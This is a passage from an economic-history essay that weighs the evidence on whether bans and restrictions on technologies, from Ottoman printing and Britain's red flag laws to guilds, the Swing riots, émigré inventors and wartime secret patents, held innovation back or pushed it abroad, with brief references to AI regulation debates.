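Demand may have been the larger obstacle. The empire had many skilled copyists, and readers valued fine handwriting. Arabic letters change shape according to their place in a word, so a printer needed far more pieces of type than for Latin script. Events after 1727 fit this explanation fairly well. Müteferrika published only 17 works, and after his death in the 1740s the press stood mostly idle for decades. If a ban alone had held back a popular technology, other printers should have followed him. But the permission excluded religious books, probably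 the largest part of the market, so slow sales of dictionaries and histories don't prove that readers didn't want printed books.

Schwartz's findings remove the decrees from Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin's account, but the rest of their argument could still hold. Officials can discourage a technology without outlawing it, and Müteferrika thought it wise to obtain a ruling from the chief religious authority as well as the sultan's permission. But informal discouragement leaves few records, so historians can't easily distinguish it from a lack of interest.

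Printers in Italy produced books in Arabic type from 1514, mainly for missionaries and scholars and for export to the Middle East. No evidence links these printers to craftsmen whom the Ottomans had turned away, so their work does not show that printing moved to Italy from the Ottoman Empire.

### Britain's red flag laws

In the 1860s British farmers and hauliers began to use traction engines, steam vehicles that could travel by road from one farm to another. Some weighed 12 to 14 tons. Members of Parliament complained of fatal accidents, frightened horses, and machines nine feet wide on lanes twelve feet wide. Railway companies and owners of horse-drawn carriages, who stood to lose business, lobbied for strict rules. Parliament passed a series of Locomotive Acts, including the famous "red flag" law of 1865.

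| Act | Speed limit (open road / town) | Person walking ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1861 | 10 mph / 5 mph | not required |
| 1865 | 4 mph / 2 mph | at least 60 yards ahead, with a red flag |
| 1878 | 4 mph / 2 mph | at least 20 yards ahead, no flag required |
| 1896 | 14 mph for light vehicles | not required for light vehicles |

The 1865 Act also required a crew of three and set fines of up to ten pounds. Acton Ayrton, an MP, argued at the time that slow engines would obstruct traffic more than fast ones, and that ten miles an hour might be better in London than two.

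The red flag laws have become a standard warning against regulating a new technology too early. Marc Andreessen, a technology investor who sits on the board of Meta, has compared resistance to AI to these laws in interviews. The economist John Quiggin (2026), in *The red flag (not that one)*, replies that Parliament passed them because of traction engines, and that it dropped the flag requirement in 1878, some years before Karl Benz built the first petrol car. When Parliament repealed the remaining rules in 1896, England had at most a few dozen cars.

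Quiggin is right about the origin of the laws and about the flag, but the 1878 Act still required someone to walk ahead of the vehicle, and it kept the speed limits. Lindsey (2026), in *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, points out that the 1865 Act covered any road vehicle driven by steam or by "any other than Animal Power". A one-ton petrol car therefore fell under rules written for a fourteen-ton engine. For about ten years, from Benz's first car to 1896, anyone who drove a car legally in Britain had to follow a pedestrian. Parliament held the car back because it had defined a traction engine too broadly and was slow to correct the definition. Andreessen's comparison is wrong if he means that Parliament saw the motor car coming and tried to stop it.

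It is much harder to show that the laws sent the car to France and Germany. Lindsey reports that commentators have long blamed the laws for a three-decade delay that cost Britain its early lead, but does not try to prove this claim. The laws can't have delayed petrol cars by more than the ten years or so before repeal. Benz and Gottlieb Daimler, the other German pioneer, were working in their own country and had not left Britain to escape the laws.

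Car output after the repeal doesn't closely match the laws either. In 1903, France made 14,100 cars, the United States 11,325, England 2,000 and Germany 1,450, according to figures from the historian James Laux reproduced by Brass Car Era. If the absence of red flag laws had determined where the industry grew, Germany should have been well ahead of England. Mokyr links Germany's poor performance, which lasted until at least 1914, to the coalition that opposed the car there.

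These two explanations are consistent in one respect, since both countries with well-known opposition to the car made far fewer cars than France. But France had other advantages, including good roads, according to *The Automobile*, a set of lecture notes from Clemson University. The notes also suggest that engineers could probably have built a car 20 years earlier, but that few people were interested in long journeys by road until the bicycle became popular. If so, the British rules of the 1860s and 1870s held back a technology that was not yet in much demand.

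Steam carriages are a better candidate for a long delay. British engineers had run steam coaches on roads in the 1830s. In the 1870s the French bell-founder Amédée Bollée built steam carriages for passengers, while British law limited any such vehicle to walking pace. British engineers might well have done more under looser rules. But the law moved work to France only if Bollée would have done less with British rivals, and nothing in his story depends on their absence.

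Repeal came quickly once wealthy car owners and makers formed what Quiggin calls a small but powerful lobby. This fits Olson's argument about concentrated interests, except that here they favoured a technology instead of opposing it. Parliament later raised the speed limit to 20 mph, and in 1931 it abolished the limit for cars. In 1934 cars killed more than 7,000 people in Britain, about 70 percent of them pedestrians and cyclists. A 30 mph limit in built-up areas followed in 1935, and deaths fell by more than 10 percent in its first year. The new limit can't be credited with the whole fall, because compulsory driving tests began in the same year.

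Quiggin concludes that societies can keep a useful technology and still greatly reduce the harm it does, and he expects the same of AI. His figures support that for cars, but they concern a technology already in wide use, so they don't show whether early rules drive an industry abroad. Lindsey raises that worry about SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI models that the governor vetoed in 2024. Critics had said the bill could push development elsewhere. The red flag laws are good evidence that a rule written for one machine can restrict a very different one, but poor evidence that the restricted industry will move to another country.

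### How long a state could hold out

Japan is the best evidence that an isolated state can hold back a technology for generations while other countries improve it. Its government controlled guns and foreign trade for more than two centuries, while its weapons fell far behind Europe's. But the long peace would have caused some of this lag even without the controls.

The evidence that large states can block a technology for long is weaker. Railway promoters in Russia had no rival ruler to turn to within the country, but the delay lasted at most a couple of decades, and the tsar approved major lines during it. Acemoglu and Robinson add Qing China, where the government kept foreigners out of mining and railway building and confined their businesses to certain ports. They concede that they know less about China than about the Ottoman Empire, and that historians disagree about why China failed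 to industrialise. The Ottoman delay in adopting printing is the longest of all, but it counts as a block only if someone was actually preventing printing. A state also did not have to be large or isolated to maintain a long ban, since England kept its ban on the gig mill for more than 250 years while trading with the rest of Europe.

In several of these countries, few people were eager to buy the technology that the state restricted. Japan's lords had no wars to fight, Ottoman readers had copyists, and Russia had little private money for railways. A government can easily maintain a ban on something few people want, and historians may then overestimate the government's power. A rough check is to look at what happened when policy changed. Turkish printing hardly grew, whereas Russian track grew about tenfold in the two decades after 1851. The Russian growth suggests that policy had been holding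 railways back, although the state was by then also promising investors a minimum return.

The choice of cases also exaggerates the effect of prohibitions. Russia, China, Japan and the Ottoman Empire were all defeated or humiliated by better-equipped powers in the nineteenth century, and historians went back through their records to find out what had gone wrong. A state that kept out a technology and suffered nothing for it would have attracted much less attention.

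The restrictions don't appear to have contributed to foreign progress in these cases, so the leakage rate was close to zero. The restricting countries still fell behind, and in both Russia and Japan a foreign military power forced the change. Both governments restricted technology that their rivals kept developing, so we can't infer from their experience how long a restriction would last if the rivals had stopped too.

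## Statistical studies of places that blocked and people who left

A data set that covers every city or parish in a region has less selection bias than a collection of famous cases, because it includes the places where nothing memorable happened. But economists can only count what somebody recorded, and hardly anyone recorded the machines that workshops never installed. They have instead used related measures, such as whether a city had guilds, how many patents its inventors took out, or how productive its workshops were a century later.

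### Italian guilds and the size of cities

Desmet and Parente (2013), in *Resistance to Technology Adoption*, asked why guilds appeared in some cities but not others, and why they eventually vanished. In their model, a new production method has a fixed cost. In a small market, no firm sells enough to cover it, so workers face no threat and don't organise. In a medium-sized market, the method would be profitable, but not enough to overcome the workers' resistance, so they form a guild and block it. In a large market, profits are high enough for firms to buy off the workers, win over the government, or set up in the countryside, where the guild has no authority. Guilds should therefore be most common in medium-sized cities, and a growing city should first gain guilds and then lose them.

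In this model, relocation is one way to defeat a guild, and it shortens the guild's life. When opening a workshop outside the city is cheaper, guilds give way at a smaller market size.

Desmet and Parente tested the theory using a database of 1,385 guilds in 55 Italian cities, with the dates when most of them began and ended. They estimated how the chance of a city having at least one guild varied with its population between 1300 and 1850. Until the middle of the eighteenth century, cities with guilds had slightly more than 35,000 people on average, compared with about 10,000 in cities without them. By 1825, the cities without guilds were larger. On average, a city had about 45,000 people when it lost its guilds.

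The estimated curve rises and then falls with city population, as predicted, but less evidence supports the fall than the rise. The published coefficients imply a peak at about 58,000 people using half-century averages and about 97,000 using yearly data. Both are well above the average size of a city with guilds, so the fall probably depends on a small number of very large cities.

The way the guilds ended raises a more serious doubt. Among guilds with a recorded reason for closing, governments abolished 90 percent by law and 10 percent closed voluntarily. In nearly every city, all the guilds disappeared at about the same time. In Padua, for example, all 32 guilds with a known closing date ended between 1805 and 1807. If each guild had lasted until its own trade became profitable enough to defeat it, the dates should have been more spread out. The Kingdom of Naples abolished guilds in large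 and small cities alike in 1821. When Desmet and Parente allow for differences between states, the falling half of the curve becomes weaker, and in the yearly data it is no longer statistically significant.

Desmet and Parente reply that no government could have abolished the guilds unless growing markets had already weakened them. They may be right, but the data can't be used to distinguish their explanation from Pfister's view that governments abolished guilds for political reasons. The database also doesn't record machines. Guilds did much besides opposing new techniques, and historians still disagree about how much they held back innovation, so abolishing a guild did not necessarily remove a barrier to new technology.

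### Competition between cities in England and China

Market size can't explain why England industrialised so long before China, because by almost any measure Chinese markets were larger. Desmet, Greif and Parente (2018) therefore revised the theory in *Spatial Competition, Innovation and Institutions*, arguing that guilds stopped resisting new technology when producers in one city could easily take customers from producers in another.

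Suppose that a city's households spend 100 coins a week on cloth, whichever technology makes it. One workshop that installs a machine can grow at its neighbours' expense. But if the city has no outside trade and every workshop installs the machine, together they still take in only 100 coins. In the model, this never leaves enough to pay for the machines and also compensate the weavers for their lost wages, however large the city becomes. Once the workshops can sell to the next city, their takings might rise to 150 coins, and they can use the extra income to pay the weavers or to overcome them in some other way. (The figures are only for illustration.)

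In Holmes and Schmitz's model, the competition comes from an area that always uses the new technology. Desmet and colleagues instead start with guilds in every city, which lets them explain how resistance can collapse even if every city has been blocking the same machine. They use "compensation" broadly to include local taxes for poor relief, private guards and lobbying for troops.

Two of their historical examples show how competition from other places weakened resistance to new machines. In 1604 the city government of Leiden refused to ban the ribbon loom because it feared that the industry would move to nearby Delft, where guilds were weaker. In the west of England, mill owners in Gloucestershire began to finish coarse cloth with gig mills in 1794, and the shearers of Wiltshire and Somerset stopped resisting the machines only after they began losing work to Gloucestershire.

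Desmet and colleagues measured competition across whole countries by calculating the distance within which an average city had as many potential customers in other cities as it had inhabitants. A shorter distance means stronger competition.

| Year | Average city size, England | Average city size, China | Distance, England | Distance, China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700 | 25,100 | 24,100 | 44 km | 71 km |
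| 1776 | 30,500 | 31,000 | 37 km | 54 km |
| 1820 | 30,300 | 33,000 | 21 km | 50 km |

English and Chinese cities were about the same size, but English cities were much closer together. The Chinese figures for these years are rough because they are projected back from an 1893 survey. In 1893, Chinese cities were 53 km apart, still farther than English cities were in 1700.

The first statistical test uses English patents. Desmet and colleagues compared the number of patents in 38 counties, in three periods around 1700, 1750 and 1800, with an index of how many people lived in other cities nearby. Counties where the index rose more also gained more patents, but a larger market was not by itself associated with more patents. If the regression uses the same units as the paper's averages, the rise in the average index over the eighteenth century goes with about 25 percent more patents. But patents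 show where people invented machines, not where they used them, and the regression includes no measure of guild resistance. Inventors in neighbouring cities may instead have learned more from one another.

For the second test, they fitted their model to England between 1400 and 1600 and calculated that guild resistance should have ended in 1822. That date falls between Parliament's repeal of the gig mill ban in 1809 and the formal end of English guild privileges in 1835. The match is less impressive because the model also uses later data. It takes the machine's productivity from woollen manufacture in the 1780s and 1790s, and its cost from the profits of a mill between 1792 and 1812.

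The model implies that resistance in China would end only when the average city reached about 38,100 people, and in 1893 the average was 31,100. Chinese guilds were indeed still blocking machinery in the late nineteenth century. When investors planned a steam cotton mill in Shanghai in 1876, the cotton cloth guild resolved that nobody should buy machine-made cloth, and local officials withheld their support because they feared riots. However, the model predicts such guilds by 1700, much earlier than most Chinese craft guilds, which date from after 1850. Desmet and colleagues explain that there was little labour-saving machinery to oppose until trade with Britain opened in 1842. This is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why China had produced so little of that machinery itself.

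The strongest reason for doubt is that the paper compares only two countries, and England and China differed in many ways besides the distance between cities. The paper describes one of these differences itself. English parishes had a legal duty to support the poor, while Chinese workers who lost their trade could expect much less help and so had more reason to fight new technology. The statistics cannot show how much of China's delay was due to weaker competition and how much to weaker poor relief.

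A ban shared by all the competing places would remove the pressure, as it would in Holmes and Schmitz's model. Desmet and colleagues expect guilds in a more competitive world to extend their control over several cities, and they note that trade unions later organised nationally and sometimes internationally.

### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

English farm labourers had no guild to protect their winter work. Much of it was threshing (separating grain from its husks), which provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. Horse-powered threshing machines made each worker about five times as productive, and water-powered ones about ten times. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began to riot, and the unrest spread to 45 counties in the name of a mythical leader, Captain Swing. By 1832 there had been more than 3,000 incidents, including arson, looting and attacks on machines.

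In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) studied 9,674 parishes in England and Wales. They used agricultural surveys and advertisements in 60 regional newspapers to locate threshing machines. Riots broke out in 26.1 percent of the parishes with a recorded machine and in 13.6 percent of those without one.

This comparison could mislead, because farmers may have avoided machines where they expected trouble, or some other local condition may have encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes with different soil. Wheat was the only grain that early machines could thresh profitably, and farmers grew less of it on heavy clay. Parishes entirely on clay had about half as many recorded machines as parishes with none, and they also had fewer riots. From this, Caprettini and Voth estimate that each additional recorded machine caused 6.4 to 6.6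 more riots. Comparing parishes directly, without the soil data, gives an estimate of fewer than 0.4.

The two estimates differ so much mainly because the sources missed most of the machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had an advertisement that mentioned one. If the sources recorded about one machine in nine everywhere, the larger estimate falls to about 0.7 riots per actual machine.

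The soil method also assumes that soil affected riots only through threshing machines. Parishes with light and heavy soils had similar populations and occupations, and similar levels of unrest before 1830, which supports this assumption. But they may still have differed in some way that mattered only in 1830. For instance, that year's poor harvest may have hit wheat-growing parishes harder.

The machines were not the only cause of the unrest, which Voth compares to a wildfire in the American Economic Association's *Kill the machines* (2020). The link between machines and riots was about three times as strong in parishes far from manufacturing towns as in those nearby, where labourers could more easily find other work. It was also stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land on which labourers had kept animals. Neither comparison uses the soil method, so both are weaker evidence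 of cause and effect.

It is much less clear whether the riots slowed the adoption of the machines. Rioters attacked 514 machines in the second half of 1830 alone, before the army suppressed the unrest and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. The abstract of a 2017 working paper by the same two economists, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that adoption and patenting in the affected areas "slowed down for decades thereafter". The main text of the article published in 2020 doesn't repeat this claim or estimate the size of any slowdown.

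Even a reliable estimate of this kind would be hard to interpret. The riots were most common where threshing machines had already spread, and those areas may have had fewer farms left to mechanise. The threat of unrest could also have kept machines out of parishes that had no riots. If so, comparing parishes with and without riots would understate the effect. Caprettini and Voth mention an Oxfordshire farmer who had so many men to employ that he had them dig with spades instead of using a plough.

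In a blog post for the LSE, Caprettini and Voth suggest that modern societies consider welfare programmes and alternative employment instead of restricting the pace of adoption. The weaker link near manufacturing towns is some evidence that other jobs help. Their study did not compare parishes that restricted machines with parishes that did not, so it provides little evidence about whether restrictions would have worked.

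### Huguenot weavers in Prussia

A government can also drive away the people who know a technique. In 1685 Louis XIV of France revoked the Edict of Nantes, which had given religious freedom to the French Protestants known as Huguenots. About 200,000 of them fled, although he had made leaving punishable by life imprisonment, deportation into slavery or death. Between 16,000 and 20,000 settled in Brandenburg-Prussia, whose ruler offered them tax exemptions, loans and temporary freedom from guild rules. Many were textile workers who brought techniques such as cotton printing and the hosiery loom.

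Hornung (2014), in *Immigration and the Diffusion of Technology*, matched lists of the Huguenots living in Prussian towns in 1700 with an official survey of 750 textile workshops in 1802. Among workshops with the same numbers of workers and looms and the same value of materials, output in 1802 was about 1.5 percent higher for each additional percentage point of Huguenots in the town's population in 1700. Huguenots averaged 5.8 percent of the population in the towns that took them in, which implies about 9 percent more output from the same inputs.

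Prussian officials sent many Huguenots to towns that had lost much of their population to plague during the Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648. Because Huguenots might also have gone to towns that were already promising, Hornung used those losses to isolate the part of the settlement pattern that did not depend on a town's prospects. The resulting estimates range from about 1.7 to 3.5 percent more output for each additional percentage point of Huguenots in a town's population.

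Hornung's estimates based on wartime losses are shaky because those losses only weakly predict where the Huguenots settled. By a common rule of thumb, the test statistic for a predictor's strength should be at least 10, but in his main versions it is between 3.7 and 5.7. When a predictor is this weak, an estimate can be far from the truth and its stated margin of error is unreliable. The statistic rises to about 15 when he counts Huguenot textile workers instead of all Huguenots, and the estimated effect is still positive. But data on wartime losses cover at most 71 towns, and a town that had lost many people may have recovered for reasons unrelated to the immigrants.

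The effect appears in textiles but not in most other industries, so general advantages of the Huguenots' towns are less likely to explain it. The effect was also slow to appear, which suggests that the techniques spread through training. Many of the early Huguenot workshops failed for lack of customers, and of the 402 textile workshops with a known founding date in a 1769 list, only one was founded before 1700. The state often required Huguenot owners to teach local apprentices, who could keep using the techniques after a workshop closed. A lasting effect of the Huguenots' privileges is harder to rule out. An industry that began with subsidies and without guild restrictions might have stayed ahead even if its founders had brought no new techniques.

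### Jewish chemists in the United States

The Nazi government began dismissing Jewish scientists in 1933, and many of them emigrated. In *German Jewish émigrés and US invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014) measured the effect of the chemists among them on American patents. Chemistry suits this method because chemists usually patent their inventions, whereas physicists' work was often classified. The data cover 166 classes of chemical invention and, according to *Jews who fled Nazis revolutionized US science, Stanford economist says* (2014), the patent histories of more than 500,000 American inventors between 1920 and 1970.

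Moser and her co-authors compared fields in which German-Jewish émigré chemists worked with fields in which only other German chemists worked. Patenting by American inventors rose 31 percent in the émigrés' fields relative to the others and stayed high into the 1950s, according to NBER's *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014).

Émigrés may have chosen fields that were about to grow in America anyway. Moser and colleagues therefore also used the fields in which dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, whether or not those chemists reached the United States. The Nazis dismissed people for being Jewish, not for the prospects of their research in America, so these fields should not have been unusually promising. This method also showed a substantial increase.

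The increase came mainly from researchers who were new to the émigrés' fields, not from higher productivity among the Americans already there. This makes the 31 percent hard to convert into a national gain, because some newcomers may have left the comparison fields. Suppose each group of fields would have produced 100 patents without the émigrés. If their arrival drew in enough inventors from the comparison fields to shift 13 patents, the totals would be 113 and 87. The émigrés' fields would be about 30 percent ahead, but the United States would have gained no patents. There probably was some national gain, since the émigrés brought knowledge and trained people, but its size can't be determined by comparing the fields.

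### What expulsion reveals about blocked technologies

Louis XIV wanted to end Protestantism in France, and the Nazis wanted to remove Jews from German life. Neither wanted to stop weaving or chemistry. The persecution changed who did the work and where, but it did not suppress a technology, since Catholic weavers kept working in France and German companies kept making chemicals.

The number of people who flee persecution is a poor guide to how many would emigrate because of a ban on a technology. A chemist barred from one line of research still has a laboratory, a home and full civil rights, and can turn to another problem, an option the Jewish chemists did not have. A ban would probably drive out a smaller share of researchers, but they might be the ones most committed to the forbidden work.

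The studies are more useful for understanding what happens after skilled people arrive. They suggest that a technique can become established in a new country if its practitioners move there. Governments have long feared this, and Britain banned skilled artisans from emigrating for many years. The process can be slow and depends on conditions at the destination. American chemistry already had laboratories and companies that could use the émigrés' knowledge, and the gain appeared within a few decades. Prussia in 1700 had few customers for fine textiles, and Hornung could measure the benefit only in data from a century later.

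Neither study can show whether the world gained or lost, because both measure only the receiving country. Suppose the arrival of émigré chemists raised American output by 31 patents. The American data would be the same whether Germany lost 50 patents by driving the chemists out or only 20. If Germany lost 50, the leakage rate is 62 percent and the world lost 19 patents. If it lost 20, the leakage rate is 155 percent and the world gained 11.

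To estimate the world total, a researcher would need to know what the refugees would have produced if they could have stayed and worked safely, and how much of their work others took over after they left. The estimate would also have to include the lost work of people who never got out, such as chemists whom the Nazis dismissed and later murdered, which American patents don't record.

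## Statistical studies of inputs and protections withdrawn

Inventors who lose one line of work can switch to another instead of leaving the country, and the theory of directed technical change predicts when they will. Economists have tested this theory with natural experiments in which a war or a political decision suddenly made one line of invention pay better or worse than another. The closest to outright suppression is an American programme that forced inventors to keep their work secret. In other cases, industries lost a raw material or a supply of workers, or inventors lost legal protection.

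### Indian cotton during the American Civil War

In 1860 the United States supplied 77 percent of Britain's raw cotton and India 17 percent. After the American Civil War began in April 1861, the Union navy blockaded Southern ports. British cotton output fell by as much as half, and manufacturers turned to India, which supplied 74 percent of imports in 1862.

Indian cotton was hard to use. Its small seeds clung to the fibres, and the saw gins that removed seeds from American cotton tended to cut Indian fibres short. The cotton also arrived full of leaves and dirt, partly because dealers added dirt to increase the weight. Mills therefore needed better gins, better openers and scutchers (which loosen and clean compressed cotton), and better dirt-removing parts for carding machines.

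Hanlon (2014), in *Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, compared British patents for these three kinds of machine with patents for 19 other kinds used to prepare and spin cotton. Relative to the others, patents for the three kinds roughly tripled during the war. Their share of the total rose from between 4 and 6 percent to a peak of more than 15 percent in 1863, then fell back to 6 percent by 1867. Patents for the other 19 kinds did not rise, so this was not a general boom in textile invention.

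Carding improvements came first, because mills could fit new parts to machines they already owned. Dobson & Barlow, a large machine maker in Bolton, took orders to alter at least 1,085 carding machines during the war. Gins took longer, and patents for them peaked only in 1863 and 1864. Dobson & Barlow seems to have made no gins before the war, but then went through four designs in four years. The new machines apparently reduced waste. Hanlon roughly calculates that British mills wasted about 22 percent of the Indian cotton they used in 1862, and between 15.5 and 17.9 percent in 1866–68.

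When the supply of one kind of cotton grows relative to another, its relative price should fall, and at first the relative price of Indian cotton did. But in October 1862 it began to recover against comparable American cotton. From 1863 until the early 1870s it stayed at or above its pre-war level, although Indian cotton was still far more plentiful relative to American cotton than before the war. Hanlon argues that better machines had made Indian cotton more useful, so mills would pay more for it. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton also became more plentiful relative to American cotton, but the quantities were too small to interest inventors, and their relative prices mostly stayed low.

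The affected group contains only three kinds of machine, so the increase could be due to chance. Under a very strict test, the probability of so large an increase arising by chance is about 4 percent. When Hanlon counts only patents whose owners paid to renew them after three years, which are probably the more valuable ones, the increase is slightly larger but the probability rises to about 12 percent. Another concern is that the price began to recover a year or more before gin patents peaked. Hanlon replies that many improvements to other machines already existed by then, and that buyers could store cotton for up to a year, so they had reason to pay more in anticipation of better gins.

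He takes another explanation more seriously. As mills and machine makers handled more Indian cotton, they may have noticed its problems and fixed them, regardless of the expected profit. The timing counts slightly against this, because patents began to rise in 1861, when Indian cotton was still only 15 percent of what British mills used.

### Farm machinery after the Bracero programme

Beginning in 1942, the Bracero programme allowed Mexican labourers to work temporarily in the United States. At its height it brought almost half a million seasonal workers a year to American farms. President Kennedy argued that it harmed the wages and employment of American farm workers. His administration made braceros more expensive to hire in 1962, and the programme ended on 31 December 1964.

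Farm wages rose in 1965, and the Secretary of Labor credited the end of the programme. But wages also rose in dozens of states that the change had not affected. In *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018) made a comparison the government had not, between states that had lost about a third of their hired seasonal labour and states that had lost none. Wages and employment were similar in the two groups. They could not rule out that ending the programme had no effect on either, but they could rule out the wage increase that their model predicts if farmers had kept the same techniques and crops. Farmers had instead adopted methods that needed less labour and changed what they grew.

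A blog post, Working Immigrants' *Melons, pickles and post-Bracero employer response* (2017), cites older research on single crops that describes both reactions. Winter melon growers cut their acreage by 26 percent and paid 67 percent higher wages. Michigan's pickling cucumber growers cut their acreage in 1965 and 1966, then expanded it in 1967 as they made more use of a mechanical harvester. If the melon estimate is right, wages could rise sharply in one crop even though average farm wages did not respond measurably.

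Farmers can adopt machines invented years earlier, so mechanisation doesn't show that inventors changed what they worked on. In *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, San (2021) looked for new inventions in 2,563 American patents for harvesting and mowing, dated between 1948 and 1985. He assigned each patent to one of 16 crops by searching its text for the crop's name. The crops differed in how much they relied on foreign workers, who in 1964 did 55 percent of the seasonal work in lettuce but only 2 percent in tobacco.

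For each additional percentage point of a crop's labour that had been foreign, its patents rose by about 3.3 percent relative to other crops after the programme ended. When San splits the crops into two halves by exposure, patents for the more exposed half rise by about 150 percent relative to the other half. The increase is 83 percent when he weights patents by how often later patents cite them, so many of the additional inventions were probably minor. Patents for the least exposed crops hardly changed, which suggests that the new harvesters did not come at the expense of inventions for those crops.

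The increase peaked three to four years after the programme ended and lasted at least 15 years. Some inventors must have had designs nearly ready in 1964 to respond so quickly, but those designs would not have sustained the increase until 1980. The response was also strongest where it would save the most labour. Harvesting took about half of the labour these crops needed, and patents for harvesting rose by 3.1 percent per percentage point of foreign labour. The estimates were 0.9 percent for tending plants and −0.5 percent for working the soil, and neither is clearly different from zero.

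Crops that relied on Mexican workers might have been about to mechanise anyway. To check, San predicted each crop's use of foreign labour from how far from Mexico it grew and how many people of Mexican origin lived in those counties in 1940. This gave estimates of 3.0 to 4.9 percent more patents for each percentage point of foreign labour. The method assumes that nothing else about those places, such as research at California's universities, began to favour mechanisation after 1964. The patent counts are also small, averaging about four per crop per year before 1965.

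The new machines did not fully make up for the lost workers. In the states that had employed braceros, farmland in the more exposed counties lost value relative to farmland elsewhere, and it had not recovered by 1982.

### World's fairs and countries without patents

An inventor without a patent can still profit from an idea by keeping it secret. A method of preserving food is easier to keep secret than a machine that any buyer can take apart. If profit guides invention, countries without patent laws should specialise in things that are easy to keep secret. Petra Moser, who later co-wrote the study of émigré chemists, tested this with the catalogues of two world's fairs, in London in 1851 and Philadelphia in 1876. The catalogues are useful because they include unpatented inventions.

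In *How Do Patent Laws Influence Innovation?*, Moser (2005) examined nearly 15,000 exhibits from countries with and without patent laws. She found no evidence that patent laws increased the amount of innovation, but strong evidence that they affected which industries it took place in. Inventors in countries without patents concentrated on a few industries, such as scientific instruments and food processing, where secrecy protected inventions relatively well.

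Most of this evidence compares different countries, which is a weakness. Switzerland had no patent law, but it had a long tradition of watchmaking, which could explain its scientific instruments. The Netherlands is a better test because it abolished patents in 1869, between the two fairs. Food processing made up a much larger share of Dutch exhibits in 1876 than in 1851. Still, this is one small country observed twice, and its food industry might have grown anyway.

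Moser (2012) found a similar response when secrecy became less effective. Chemical inventors began to patent more after advances in chemistry in the late nineteenth century made it easier to work out what a rival's product contained. The same research helps explain why patent laws had so little effect on the total. Britain had a patent law in 1851, but 89 percent of British exhibits that year were unpatented, so most of those inventors would have lost little if Parliament had abolished the law.

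Weaker patents may even encourage invention. After Prussia annexed several German territories in 1866, they came under its patent law, which made patents harder to get. Donges and Selgert (2021) found that the number of world's fair exhibits from these territories then rose, which they attribute to stronger competition and a freer spread of knowledge. Because a patent keeps other inventors out, withdrawing it can open a field to them as well as make the field less profitable.

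### Secret patents in the Second World War

In July 1940 the US Congress allowed the Patent Office to order an applicant to keep an invention secret if disclosing it might harm national defence. The office then withheld the patent, and from 1941 an applicant who disclosed the invention risked two years in prison. During the war the office issued more than 11,000 secrecy orders, roughly one for every 25 applications, on subjects including radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. It lifted almost all of them on 30 November 1945.

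*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross 2022) compares firms that received secrecy orders on a large share of their wartime patent applications in a field with firms that received them on a small share. The estimates imply that going from none to all of its applications under secrecy orders would make a firm 27 percentage points less likely to patent anything in that field in 1946–50, relative to its pre-war record. The figure was still 25 points in 1956–60.

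The chance that a firm would patent in any field in 1946–50 fell by a similar amount, so firms did not simply move to other fields. The drop was 61 percentage points for firms that had worked in only one field before the war, compared with 32 for firms that had worked in several. Firms with wartime government research contracts showed no clear decline, perhaps because they still had a customer for inventions they could not sell openly.

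The orders also affected people who might have built on the secret inventions. An application from 1940 could stay secret for five years, but one from 1945 only for months. Gross used this difference to estimate the effect of longer secrecy, adjusting for how often later patents cited ordinary inventions of the same age and type. Among firms without government contracts, secret inventions from 1945 were about 15 percent more likely than those from 1940 to receive at least one citation. This gap came mainly from patents filed three or four years after the original, and then faded. He concludes that a generation of follow-on inventions was missing, but that inventors did not permanently forget the ideas.

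To find out what reached the market, he searched the product catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical company, for chemical terms that had first appeared in patent titles during the war. About a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogues, but almost none of the terms from secret patents did in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 there was no significant difference. Secrecy apparently delayed these products by a few years, but the evidence comes from a single company, and customers may have bought substitutes.

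The orders seem to have achieved their immediate purpose of keeping inventions secret. New technical terms from the secret patents did not become more common in other patents and in books until 1945. But this evidence doesn't cover what foreign governments learned from spies.

Patents are an imperfect measure of invention, because a firm that had received many secrecy orders might have gone on inventing but stopped applying for patents. Gross thinks this is unlikely to be the main reason patenting fell, because small firms reacted most, and large firms are usually the ones that switch between patents and trade secrets. The end of the war may explain some of the decline, since firms with many secret inventions had probably worked on military technology, and the government needed less of it after 1945. But the fields with the most secrecy orders grew faster than others both before and after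 the war. Their growth also makes it unclear whether the programme reduced American invention as a whole, because other firms may have replaced the ones that left.

### How large and how fast the responses were

| Study | What was lost | Change in patents | Time of largest change | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanlon | American cotton | about 3 times as many for machines suited to Indian cotton | third year of the war | until one or two years after the war |
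| San | Mexican farm labour | about 2.5 times as many harvesting patents in more exposed crops | three to four years after the programme ended | at least 15 years |
| Gross | permission to patent, publish or sell freely | 27 points less likely to patent in a field in 1946–50, if all applications there were secret | 1951–55 | until at least 1960 |

The increases after the two shortages were similar in size, and both peaked within about four years. The figure for secrecy is a change in the chance of filing any patent, so it can't be compared directly with those increases. Moser's two fairs were 25 years apart, which is too long a gap to show how quickly inventors moved.

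Mexican contract labour never returned on the same scale, which probably explains why interest in harvesters lasted. American cotton did return, but patents for machines suited to Indian cotton fell back even before Indian imports did. Inventors may have expected American cotton to recover, or already solved the easiest problems. In terms of the clean and dirty model, four years of war were apparently too short for Indian cotton technology to overtake American cotton technology.

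Firms' retreat from the fields covered by wartime secrecy orders continued for more than a decade after the orders ended. Gross suggests that firms may find it costly to go back once they have built up staff and equipment for a new line of research. Congress also made the secrecy powers permanent in 1951, so firms had reason to fear new orders.

### Why a shortage differs from a ban

People still wanted cloth during the cotton shortage. As an illustration, suppose a mill sells cloth for £100 and uses £30 of American cotton to make it. If the price of that cotton doubles, a machine that lets the mill use £30 of Indian cotton instead is worth up to £30 for every £100 of cloth. If Parliament had banned cotton cloth, that machine and every other cotton-spinning machine would have been worth nothing. Inventors would have had to turn to wool or linen, and their reward would have depended on how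 willing customers were to wear those instead.

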